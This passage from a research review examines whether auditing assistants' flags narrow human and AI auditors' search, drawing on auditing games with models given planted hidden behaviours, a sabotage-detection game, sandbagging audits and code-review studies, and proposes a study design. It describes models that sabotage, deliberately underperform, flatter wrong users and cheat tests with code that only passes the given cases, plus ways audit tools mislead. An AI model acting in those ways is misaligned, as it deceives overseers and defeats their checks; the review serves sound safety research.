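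The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target model in every condition, and in most it also had one extra tool. Once it had written 25,000 tokens, it had to name up to ten suspected behaviours, and another model judged whether any of them matched the planted one. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of target model and tool.

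One of the extra tools gave the auditor flags much like those in a real audit. An automated tester called Petri held about 318 conversations with each target model, based on 106 starting scenarios. A judge model scored each conversation for concerning behaviour and for bizarre behaviour. The auditor could read summaries of the 50 conversations with the highest combined scores and open the full transcripts.

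The table shows how often the auditor named the planted behaviour. The row for the other 12 behaviours is calculated from the published figures.

| Planted behaviour | Chat only | Chat and the tester's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs (27%) | 41 of 64 runs (64%) |
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs (94%) | 37 of 64 runs (58%) |
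| The other 12 together | about 241 of 768 runs (31%) | about 199 of 768 runs (26%) |
| All 14 | 35.5% | 30.9% |

The gain on the first behaviour and the loss on the second almost cancel out. Sheshadri and colleagues picked these two as examples, so they are probably among the largest changes in each direction. Both changes are too big to be chance variation between runs, although each was measured on only four target models. The overall loss of 4.6 points comes from the other 12 behaviours, which the auditor found somewhat less often on average when it had the summaries.

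Longer conversations explain the gain. A model's tendency to give in to users shows more reliably over several turns, and Petri's conversations could run to 15 turns, whereas the auditor often asked a single question and moved on.

The audit transcripts help explain the losses. When the auditor read the summaries, it questioned the target model about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of these runs, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model had a self-preservation goal. It almost never raised such ideas with chat alone. This change in questioning parallels the eye-tracking data from radiology, but it is much larger than the few hundredths of a fixation per second that Taib and colleagues measured.

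The ideas also suited these target models poorly. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that most of Petri's standard scenarios give a model an opportunity for sabotage, which has little to do with most of the planted behaviours. The assistant's coverage was therefore probably low, and a tester with better-matched scenarios might have produced an overall gain.

### How much of the loss is narrowing

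The drop from 94 to 58 per cent counts as narrowing only if the summaries did not flag the behaviour. They probably did not, but the published results do not show which summaries mentioned animals. The auditor also missed a planted behaviour that the summaries reported directly. It makes the model more and more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and the auditor mistook this for flattery. Some of the overall loss may therefore come from misread flags.

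The token budget may also be one reason the auditor asked fewer questions. The auditor used up some of its 25,000 tokens reasoning about the tool's summaries, although the summaries themselves did not count towards the limit. Losing questions this way would still be narrowing, just as it is when an auditor spends two days on a wrong flag, though a larger budget might reduce the loss. A real audit allows much more time, but it also produces many more flags.

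The researchers kept prompting the auditor to continue until it had used its budget, so stopping early can't explain the loss. The limit of ten final answers might have contributed, because an auditor with a long list of suspicions from the summaries may have dropped a correct one that it had found itself. In that case, its report would have become narrower but its search would not.

The summaries might also have lowered the auditor's success simply because they were long and mostly irrelevant. Some results for other tools suggest this. On the target models with the stronger training against confessing, five tools that read or altered activations lowered the auditor's success by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 points, close to the 4.6 points for the summaries. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the auditor 50 equally long summaries of unremarkable conversations. If it did just as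 badly, the problem would be general distraction rather than the particular suspicions the tester raised.

A more capable auditor might be better at ignoring unhelpful summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 is far less capable than the best models of late 2026, which may partly explain its difficulty with misleading material. But what a tool leaves out can still affect stronger models. In the CHIVE test, Claude Opus 4.8 became less willing to say that an edit mattered after seeing a tool's description of the activations.

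The central finding holds despite these explanations. The researchers decided which runs had access to the summaries and used the same target models in both conditions, so the summaries caused the auditor to miss faults it would otherwise have found. It is unclear how much of this effect came from the auditor following the flags, and whether a better auditor with more time would be affected as much.

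### Tools that helped and tools that misled

Flags can also lead the auditor to ask questions it would not have thought of. One planted behaviour makes the model sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific laws. In one version of this model, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The tool listed features related to AI governance and to criticism of government, and the auditor followed them up with questions about AI policy until the bias showed.

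Here *p*₀ was close to zero, so the flags could help much more than they could hurt. An activation oracle did even better, succeeding in 14 of 16 runs. But interpretability was not essential, since two tools that only varied the prompts succeeded in 15 of 16.

A correct flag does not always lead to a finding. Another planted behaviour makes the model cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, a good clue, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for this cheating. The assistant's coverage alone is therefore a poor predictor of how many faults an auditor will find, because she also has to recognise what a flag means and think of a test for it.

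The worst tool was honesty steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the target model's activations to make its answers more honest. The auditor saw the steered answer to every question next to the normal one, so it lost no information, but its success rate still fell from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent. The steered answers often included confessions to faults the models did not have, and the auditor spent its effort investigating these.

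The loss is nearly three times as large as with Petri's summaries. False confessions seem especially distracting, perhaps because they look like what an auditor hopes to find.

The three most successful tools gave the auditor all the target model's responses to up to 100 varied prompts written by an auxiliary model, without flagging any as suspicious. Their success rates ranged from 51.6 to 58 per cent. The contrast with Petri's summaries fits the idea that auditors search more widely when they get more material rather than a selection.

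The three tools also prompted the target model in unusual ways that made it more likely to reveal what it had learned, so this is not a clean test of that idea. Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve made the auditor do worse.

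Success on the easiest group of models rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, averaged over the five tools that used activations, but it fell on the harder groups. A developer that tested such a tool only on easy models would conclude that it helps, and might then use it on a model where it lowers the success rate.

### Planted faults compared with real ones

Planting a fault can damage the rest of the model, which affects what an auditing game measures. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the small models that Zhong and colleagues had trained to follow hidden rules. These models scored 86 per cent as well as the original model on a test of general chat quality, but only 47 per cent on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked.

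Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules with a different training method that did less damage. They compared the two versions using the logit lens, a tool that turns activations from the middle of a model directly into likely next words. The logit lens became better at revealing the hidden rule, and it improved most in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. A tool can therefore look useless in an auditing game because the target model is damaged.

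Damage to the target model could also hide narrowing. If the model chats so badly that an unaided auditor learns little from talking to it, *p*₀ is low and the flags can't reduce it much. But planting can also make faults too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes only a small, readable part of a model, whereas a fault that arises by itself may be more spread out. The measured size of any narrowing in a game could therefore be too high or too low.

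Karvonen and colleagues similarly question whether a tool that helps auditors find planted behaviours also helps them find naturally occurring ones.

Another limitation is that a game usually scores only the fault the red team planted. Sheshadri and colleagues searched 11,060 audit transcripts for other faults and found one they could reproduce, in which some target models continued past the end of their answer and wrote the user's next message. An error in the training data caused this behavior, which occurred in about a fifth of the transcripts they sampled.

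They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. But an auditor who had reported only this fault in the original models would have scored nothing, although the fault was real. The scores also would not have shown whether flags had drawn auditors away from it.

### A human auditor who looked past the summary

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) describes a game that closely resembled a real audit. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's pre-release audits, had two hours to work out which of five models would sabotage the company's work. Three would, and had not been trained to hide it. The other two were meant to be harmless.

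Before Bowman began, an internal version of Petri tested the models with the settings of a real audit, which produce about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. He received a summary report and average scores for each model, and could also read the transcripts.

He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for the three saboteurs and below 50 per cent for the two harmless models. The automated results alone would have exposed only one saboteur. For the other two saboteurs, the overall summary did not mention sabotage as a concern, and the average scores were no higher than those of the harmless models.

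The tester's summaries and scores for individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage correctly, but when it combined thousands of transcripts into one report, the report identified it in only one in three cases.

Treutlein and colleagues think other misbehaviour may have hidden the signs, since all five models behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones. If the harmless models had behaved as well as the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the scores alone would have been enough to identify the saboteurs.

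Bowman found the two remaining saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. High scores for bizarre behaviour also led him to many examples. He evidently did not conclude that a model was sound because the summary mentioned no problem, whereas some readers of mammograms may have drawn that kind of conclusion from films with no prompts. This is encouraging, but he was an expert on this kind of audit and knew he was looking for sabotage.

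He still relied on the assistant to decide what to read. With two hours for five models, he had an average of 24 minutes for each, enough for 12 transcripts if each takes two minutes to read. If 1 per cent of a model's transcripts show sabotage, 12 chosen at random would include at least one of them only about 11 per cent of the time, so the assistant's ranking gave him a large advantage.

He would probably have missed a fault that appeared only in low-scoring transcripts. That would count as narrowing only if he would have been more likely to find it without the scores, and the game cannot show this because nobody worked without them.

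The game also suited the tester, because Petri's scenarios are good at provoking sabotage and these saboteurs made little effort to hide what they did. In AuditBench, the tester looked for sabotage in models that mostly had other faults, and its summaries did more harm than good on average. The two results are compatible if an assistant helps mainly with the kinds of fault it was built to find. But the studies differ in too many other ways to prove this, including whether the auditor was a person or an AI model.

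### Other games with human auditors

The game by Marks and colleagues does not test whether an assistant's flags narrow auditors' attention, because the human teams had no AI assistant. The target model also had only one planted fault, so nobody could measure whether finding one fault led a team to miss another.

Even if the teams had used an assistant, four would have been far too few to estimate the success rate reliably. Three successes out of four give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 19 to 99 per cent.

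People can also give a flag too little weight. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team of three or four people to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. In the first phase, the team had 160 hours of work and classified only one model correctly. It missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly judged all three sound ones to be underperforming. In a second phase, the team could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly.

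Taylor and colleagues blame the first result on relying too much on reading transcripts and varying prompts. The team also had probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. The probes correctly flagged one of the underperforming models, but they raised false alarms about others, and the team found the probe results hard to interpret and trust.

The red team gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to produce false alarms. An auditor who learns to distrust a noisy assistant may be less prone to narrow her attention to what it flags, but she also loses the benefit of its correct flags.

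Another recent study tested human auditors on records of AI safety research instead of models. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave 25 people AI-written audits of records with planted faults. On average, these people scored 25.2 per cent at identifying the major faults, compared with 27.9 per cent for a single AI-written audit. Nobody worked without AI help, so the people may have missed faults because they followed the AI-written audits or because the faults were hard to find.

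*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), by Park, Barreto and colleagues, compares how the same 71 students tested a shopping chatbot with and without AI help. The researchers had planted no faults in the chatbot, so they could not count how many the students missed.

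## Evidence from people reviewing code and testing models with AI help

Code review is closer to auditing than mammogram reading is. A reviewer reads someone else's program and looks for an unknown number of faults of many kinds, often starting from an AI's comments. Code review is also easier to study than auditing, because researchers can plant faults in short programs and recruit professional developers to look for them.

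### Developers who start from an AI's review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, reports the experiment that comes closest to testing for narrowing. Twenty-nine developers, with an average of 11 years' programming experience, reviewed programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a maze generator and a stopwatch. Each of the six programs had a Java and a Python version, and the researchers planted 48 issues across the twelve versions. These ranged from duplicated code and misleading documentation to logic errors.

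Most of the developers reviewed several programs, each under a different condition. In one condition, they had no AI review. In another, they started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4) and could keep, change or delete its comments and add their own. In the third, they started from a review that named every planted issue. The researchers had written this review themselves and used ChatGPT only to rephrase it, but told the developers it was automatic. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 for each condition.

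| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review (average) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that developers kept (average) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
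| Time per review (average) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

On average, developers kept 89 per cent of the issues that ChatGPT raised. Their final reviews were longer than those of developers without AI, but contained no more of the planted issues. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted issues an average of 2.2 and ChatGPT's other comments 1.6. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI review helped people report more minor issues but no more serious ones. Most of the planted issues were serious only by comparison, since they just made the code harder to maintain. But ChatGPT also missed some real errors, such as a number converter that used base 8 instead of 16 for hexadecimal.

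The AI reviews saved no time, probably because developers had to read each comment and check it against the code. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant.

### Whether the developers searched less

As a group, the developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews commented on 23 per cent fewer lines than those without AI. Individual reviews did not cover significantly fewer lines, but they overlapped more. Tufano and colleagues think reviewers concentrated on the places the AI had flagged.

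Some of this overlap is automatic, however, because two people who keep the same comment on the same line will overlap there even if both read the whole program carefully. The researchers also recorded where developers commented, not where they looked, so nobody knows which lines they read and judged to be fine.

Developers kept an average of 7.1 of ChatGPT's issues and reported 11.8 in total, so they added nearly five others. A later paper, *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), overstates this result by describing reviewers as focusing only on the locations in the AI's review.

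The planted issues are better evidence. Tufano and colleagues do not report separately how often developers found the ones that ChatGPT had missed, but a rough estimate is possible. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42 per cent of the planted issues on average. If developers kept nine in ten of those, they would have got about 38 of the 50 per cent of planted issues they reported from ChatGPT. The other 12 points would have come from the 58 per cent that ChatGPT had missed, which makes *p*₁ about 21 per cent.

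Developers without AI also found 50 per cent overall, but *p*₀ depends on which issues they found:

| Share of ChatGPT's correct flags that unaided developers would find | *p*₀ on the issues ChatGPT missed | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 29 points |
| 70% | 36% | 14 points |
| 90% | 21% | none |

For there to have been no narrowing, unaided developers must have found nine in ten of the issues that ChatGPT flagged and one in five of the rest. Such a large gap seems unlikely, even though issues that are easy for an AI are often easy for people too, so the figures point to some narrowing. This evidence is weak because the estimate mixes medians with averages and the samples are small. Under the researchers' statistical model, ChatGPT's review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted issue. The researchers acknowledge that the study may be too small and call for replications.

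A better estimate could come from the existing data, which are public. Every developer who started from an AI review of a given program version received the same ChatGPT review, so the planted issues divide cleanly into flagged and unflagged ones, and anyone could calculate *p*₀ and *p*₁. The Python stopwatch would be especially interesting because it had four planted issues and ChatGPT raised no issues at all, which makes its review similar to a mammogram without any marks.

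### Better assistants but no replication

GPT-4 is far behind the models that developers use in late 2026, and AI reviewers have improved quickly. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, still found that Copilot often missed critical security flaws and commented mainly on matters such as style and typing errors. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested newer agents on 1,000 past code changes from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments in 71.9 per cent of cases, compared with 47.7 per cent for a model from five months earlier.

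An assistant can raise total detection more easily if it flags a larger share of the issues. ChatGPT flagged 42 per cent, so total detection rises only if the detection rate for flagged issues increases by more than about 1.4 times as much as the rate for unflagged issues falls. If an assistant flags 72 per cent, the increase only has to exceed about 0.4 times the fall.

But the agents found a smaller share of the bugs that reviewers most need help with. The best agent identified 79.6 per cent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change became part of the project, and 64.2 per cent of those found only afterwards. Agents also did much worse on a company's private code, where bugs more often depended on knowledge of the wider project. These tests involved no human reviewers, who may search less carefully for unflagged bugs as the assistant becomes more reliable.

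No one appears to have repeated the experiment by Tufano and colleagues with a newer model. Yang and colleagues still cite it as a warning against trusting AI reviews too much, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias among code reviewers as a topic for future controlled studies. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred starting from the AI's findings over asking it questions as they went, although their preference depended on how well they knew the code.

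### Comments that did not distract reviewers

An older experiment with human comments found no narrowing. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) asked 85 developers to review a code change, and showed some of them an earlier reviewer's comment about one bug. The researchers expected the comment to help people find a second bug of the same type and to distract them from a bug of another type.

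Developers found the other type of bug about as often with the comment as without it, so there was no sign that the comment distracted them. When the comment concerned a missing check for an empty value, which reviewers seldom look for, developers were also much more likely to find the second example of that bug. A flag can therefore remind people of a kind of fault without making them overlook others.

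This study is the most direct evidence against narrowing in code review, because it measured how often developers found unflagged bugs both with and without a flag on another bug. But it was too small to detect a moderate effect. It used two code changes, so an even split would put about 21 developers in each group, and differences of less than about 30 percentage points could easily be chance. One comment from a colleague also gives little reason to think that the rest of the code is sound. A review with nine comments looks like the result of a complete search, so developers may be more likely to assume that the passages it doesn't mention are sound.

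In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI gave paid code reviewers critiques from CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs. The reviewers wrote more complete critiques with this help than without it. They often kept or deleted the model's comments but less often added new ones. Together, the reviewers and the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, and the reviewers contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

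This looks like narrowing, but it may have made reviewers miss few bugs that they would otherwise have caught. Reviewers working alone caught far fewer of the planted bugs than the model did, partly because they did not always know the software libraries involved. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues had earlier found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Both studies are evidence that people catch more of the faults a model flags, but neither rules out that they also miss more of the faults it doesn't flag.

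### Code labelled as AI-written

A label can attract attention without pointing to any fault. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as the work of an invented AI tool and shown with the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage was labelled for only some participants, so differences in the code cannot explain the results.

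Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by about 5 seconds (33 per cent) for a six-line passage and 15 seconds (60 per cent) for a more complex 25-line one. But the distance their eyes jumped between fixations did not change. Khojah and colleagues use this distance to measure thoroughness, because short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. Many participants believed they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, which is another reason not to rely on an auditor's own account of her search.

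Twelve of the 32 participants changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI expected its logic to be sound and focused on readability and consistency, while those who distrusted it checked the logic. An auditor could similarly narrow her search by no longer checking for the kinds of fault she expects the assistant to catch. Eye-tracking alone would not reveal this, because a person can look at a line for a long time and check only its style.

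This result contrasts with Tufano and colleagues' study, in which developers seemed to follow the AI's findings. Reviewers here may have kept scrutinizing the code because a label, unlike an AI review, left them to find the faults themselves. The comparison is only suggestive. Khojah and colleagues planted faults to make the task realistic but did not measure how many people found. They also compared the same passages with and without a label, so it is unclear whether the extra time came at the expense of unlabelled code.

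### Searching for failures together with a language model

AdaTest++ is an early tool for testing one language model with the help of another. The auditor can describe the test cases they want in plain language, such as sentences that refer to a person's criminal history. The tool generates them and shows how the target model responds, and the auditor decides whether each response passes. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues had six practitioners at a technology company use the tool for half an hour each. Three looked for biased judgements by a program that classifies text as positive, negative or neutral, and three looked for false answers from a chatbot based on GPT-3.

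They found an average of 27.6 failures in the classifier and 19.6 in the chatbot. The assistant had generated the tests for 80 per cent of the classifier failures and 64 per cent of the chatbot failures. The six created 27 topics of their own, only two of which overlapped. This contrasts with the overlap among the code reviewers, perhaps because the assistant responded to each person's requests instead of giving everyone the same list.

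A supplied list of topics did seem to influence what participants tested at the start. Those who tested the classifier received 13 topics, such as age and religion, and stayed within them. Those who tested the chatbot received only two example failures and drew on their own experience. One wrote arithmetic questions because a children's maths book was nearby. However, the classifier instructions also asked for bias related to identity, so the list may not have caused the difference.

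The participants also narrowed their own searches. One suspected that the classifier was biased against Mormons and requested biased sentences about them but no neutral ones for comparison. Two others did not save tests that the chatbot passed. The AI investigators in Anthropic's auditing game similarly fixated on early hypotheses. An assistant that produces whatever tests the auditor requests can make this worse by quickly supplying more examples that fit what she already believes. All the participants worked with the assistant, so their study provides no estimate of *p*₀.

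### Trusting interpretability displays

An auditor can also overlook a fault that a tool shows her. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company examining a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The data scientists had charts showing how much each input, such as age or education, contributed to the prediction.

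The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the chart at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike, and one who noticed it decided that it "makes sense". On average, participants recognised 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers had designed a question to bring out each one. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

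In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about it and rated it just as ready for use. People with more machine learning experience tended to rate the model as less ready. Kaur told MIT Technology Review, in *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020), that automation bias was an important factor the team had not considered.

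This is evidence of misplaced trust but not of narrowing, because the charts displayed several of the problems that participants missed. An auditor who sees an odd feature in the target model may likewise invent a harmless explanation for it. The study had no group working without the charts, so it cannot show whether the charts made people worse at finding problems.

### How closely these tasks resemble an audit

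| Study | Open search space | Rare, serious faults | Expert users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tufano and colleagues | Partly: many kinds of issue, but short programs | No: about four issues per program | Yes, professional developers |
| Spadini and colleagues | Partly: one code change | No | Mostly, with varied experience |
| McAleese and colleagues | Partly: one piece of code | Often serious, but not rare | Experienced programmers, but not always in the relevant libraries |
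| Khojah and colleagues | Partly: short files | No: several faults per file | Yes, software practitioners |
| Rastogi and colleagues | Yes | No: nearly one failure a minute | Technology workers, but not specialist auditors |
| Kaur and colleagues | No: questions pointed to the problems | No | Data scientists with varied experience |

None of these tasks combines all three features of an audit. Only AdaTest++ gave people an open search space, and failures were so common that testers could hardly avoid them. The code reviewers were more like expert auditors, but they could read an entire program in less than an hour, while an auditor has to leave most of the material unread.

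The lack of rare faults is probably the most important limitation of these experiments. If flags do more harm when targets are rare, as they did in the artificial mammogram task by Drew and colleagues, these experiments understate how much flags would narrow auditors' attention in a real audit.

The participants' motives could have the opposite effect. A developer reviewing a toy program for an experiment has little reason to look beyond the list of issues they are given, whereas an auditor may feel responsible for a model that millions of people will use. Professional reviewers checking security-critical changes to a large codebase would be a closer match for auditors, because they also look for rare, serious faults in more material than they can read.

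## How to design a study that would detect narrowing in audits

Researchers could detect narrowing by giving human auditors models with planted faults and withholding some of the assistant's flags at random. They would then compare how often auditors find the same unflagged faults with and without the assistant's help. Each step has a precedent in radiology or in auditing games, but nobody appears to have combined them.

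### The quantity to estimate

The experiment should estimate an auditor's chance of finding the same fault under three conditions: when she sees no flags (*p*₀), when she sees the assistant's flags but this fault isn't flagged (*p*₁), and when the assistant flags it (*p*₂). Narrowing is *p*₀ − *p*₁, averaged over faults and auditors, and the gain from a flag is *p*₂ − *p*₀. A company can combine these two figures with the share of faults its own assistant flags to work out whether the assistant raises or lowers total detection.

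The unit of data is a fault inspection, which is one auditor's opportunity to find one fault. Judges decide whether the auditor's report describes the fault, without knowing what help she had. She should be free to list any number of suspicions, because a limit could make her leave out a correct finding of her own.

### Withholding flags at random

An assistant tends to miss the faults that people also find hard. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) reports that readers working without prompts in the British CAD trial missed 14 per cent of the cancers that the software marked correctly but 57 per cent of the others. Prompts cannot have caused this 43-point gap, since the readers saw none. In a study that only compared flagged with unflagged faults, such a gap would look like narrowing, which is why the results of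 Gilbert and colleagues are hard to interpret.

Comparing the same unflagged faults with and without assistance avoids this mistake but leaves two problems. If nearly all the unflagged faults are hard, *p*₀ is low, so the flags can't reduce detection by much. And if assistance affects flagged and unflagged faults differently, their difficulty could be the cause instead of the flags.

A study can detect narrowing by randomly withholding some of the assistant's correct flags. Researchers plant at least two faults that the assistant can detect in each target model, so that each assisted auditor has both a correct flag to follow and an unflagged fault they could miss. They toss a coin before each session to decide which flag the auditor sees. With two faults, X and Y, about half of the assisted auditors see a flag on X and have to find Y themselves, and the rest see the reverse. Each fault is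 then flagged for some auditors and unflagged for others, so differences in difficulty cancel out on average.

*Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng, 2001) reports a similar experiment in which seven radiologists read mammograms without marks and with four sets of marks. Each set marked either 90 or 50 per cent of the abnormalities and averaged either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. Less accurate marks led the radiologists to miss more abnormalities in unmarked areas.

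*Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms* (Poller, Zheng and colleagues, 2002) describes a related experiment with a single radiologist, whose detection rate in unmarked areas fell from 76 per cent without marks to between 43 and 60 per cent with them. Part of that fall could be because the unmarked abnormalities were harder to detect, if the marks went to the easier ones. But detection in unmarked areas also fell when the researchers only added false marks, which should not change which abnormalities are unmarked.

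Removing a flag from an audit takes more care than removing a mark from an image, because the researchers must also remove any trace of the fault from the assistant's summary, scores and ranking of transcripts without leaving a visible gap. A live assistant might reveal the fault when asked, so a first experiment should use a fixed written report.

If researchers plant two faults and the assistant flags only one, its coverage is 50 per cent, and auditors who notice this will rightly stop assuming that whatever it leaves unflagged is sound. Planting five faults and withholding one flag raises coverage to 80 per cent and still leaves one unflagged fault per session. Researchers should tell auditors the approximate coverage at the start, because it affects how they treat what the assistant doesn't flag. They should also get auditors' consent beforehand to alter the assistant's reports, and tell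 them afterwards which flags were missing.

Randomly withholding the assistant's flags makes the study less realistic, because the assistant can detect the withheld faults, whereas in a real audit it fails to flag faults because it cannot detect them. Researchers could also give some models a fault that the assistant cannot detect and analyse that fault separately.

### Preparing the target models

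Researchers first need to confirm that each planted fault is present. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 50 scenarios designed to bring out each behaviour and counted how often it appeared. If one model has several faults, researchers should check for each fault after planting them all, since one could weaken another.

Wang and colleagues recommend further checks for side effects. They test whether the fault disappears when its trigger is absent, and whether the model has kept its general knowledge and can still hold a conversation. They also ask another AI to distinguish the model's written reasoning from the original model's, and an accuracy near 50 per cent means that it can't. If planting the fault has damaged the model, researchers can average its weights with the original's, which makes it behave more normally but may weaken the fault.

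The faults should be of several kinds, including omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and the reviewers together caught 93. In all seven that they missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A comparable fault in a coding helper would be failing to mention that it had skipped a test.

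Pilot sessions can show how hard each fault is to find. Most faults should have a *p*₀ between 30 and 80 per cent, which leaves room for flags to lower it. The researchers also need some models without planted faults, to count false alarms.

### The arms of the experiment

Every auditor has the same total time and a large archive of the target model's transcripts, and can chat with the model. Time spent on the assistant's report counts toward that total. The arms differ in what else the auditors receive.

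| Arm | What else the auditor receives |
|---|---|
| Unaided | Interpretability tools that she directs herself |
| Flags from the start | The same tools and the assistant's report, without the withheld flag |
| Flags after a first search | The same tools, then the same report once she has submitted a first list of findings |
| No flags | The same tools and an equally long report that flags nothing |
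| Transcripts only | Nothing |

The main comparison is between unaided auditors and auditors who see the assistant's flags from the start. If those who see the flags find fewer of the unflagged faults, the other arms help to explain why.

Like auditors who receive flags, those in the "no flags" arm lose time reading a report and know that an assistant has looked at the model, but they have no flags to follow. If they miss as many faults as auditors with flags, the lost time or the reassurance of a clean report would be enough to explain why both groups find fewer faults than unaided auditors. If they do as well as unaided auditors, the flags must be responsible. To separate lost time from reassurance, a few auditors in this arm could receive a report that only describes how the archive was collected.

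A study can test whether an independent first search protects auditors from narrowing by delaying the assistant's flags until the auditors have listed their own findings. It can also compare these first lists with what unaided auditors have found by the same time. If the first lists are shorter, the auditors are searching less carefully because they expect the assistant to help later.

The "transcripts only" arm shows whether looking inside the target model helps at all. When Karvonen and colleagues made this comparison with AI agents as auditors, none of the tools improved on the transcript alone. If the same were true of human auditors, even slight narrowing would be reason enough not to use the assistant's readings of activations.

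### Rotating models and conditions

Auditors can see each model only once, whereas radiology researchers can show people the same images repeatedly. In the pilot study *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with invented AI results.

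Different auditors therefore have to see the same model in different arms. With five arms and five models, the rotation could look like this:

| Auditor | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unaided | Flags first | Flags later | No flags | Transcripts |
| 2 | Flags first | Flags later | No flags | Transcripts | Unaided |
| 3 | Flags later | No flags | Transcripts | Unaided | Flags first |
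| 4 | No flags | Transcripts | Unaided | Flags first | Flags later |
| 5 | Transcripts | Unaided | Flags first | Flags later | No flags |

Every auditor works once in each arm and every model appears once in each arm, so differences in auditors' skill or models' difficulty cannot favour one arm. The researchers should randomise the order in which each auditor takes the models. Otherwise, they could not separate the effect of the flags from the effect of practice, a weakness of the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues.

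Rotation does not prevent auditors from carrying lessons between sessions. In the shopping chatbot study by Park and colleagues, 12.9 per cent of the prompts students wrote themselves caused a failure when they had AI help, compared with 4.4 per cent when they did not. The students may have learned from the assistant's suggestions. If auditors do the same, those who start with flags will later search better unaided, which will make the flags look more harmful than they are. Analysing each auditor's first session separately would show whether this matters, though with far less data.

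### What to record

The number of unflagged faults that auditors miss shows whether narrowing occurs but not how. Other measures can help to identify the process.

| Measure | Process it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of opened transcripts, features and test prompts that no flag led to | Flags draw attention away from everything else |
| Hypotheses that the assistant did not suggest | Flags limit the auditor's idea of what a fault could be |
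| Time between dealing with the last flag and stopping | The search ends sooner |
| Confidence that the model has no fault of a given kind | Silence counts as evidence of soundness |
| Suspicions noted but not reported, and false alarms on sound models | The threshold for reporting rises |

The first two measures require a record of where each idea came from. In the chatbot study, students appeared to search more widely with AI help, sending more prompts (310 instead of 248) and trying more kinds of attack (3.3 instead of 2.5 on average). But they wrote only 132 of the 310 prompts themselves, 47 per cent fewer than without help. Even those 132 may not all have been independent, because some students said their own prompts had begun to resemble the assistant's. Judges should therefore compare each hypothesis with the assistant's report without knowing whether the auditor had seen that report.

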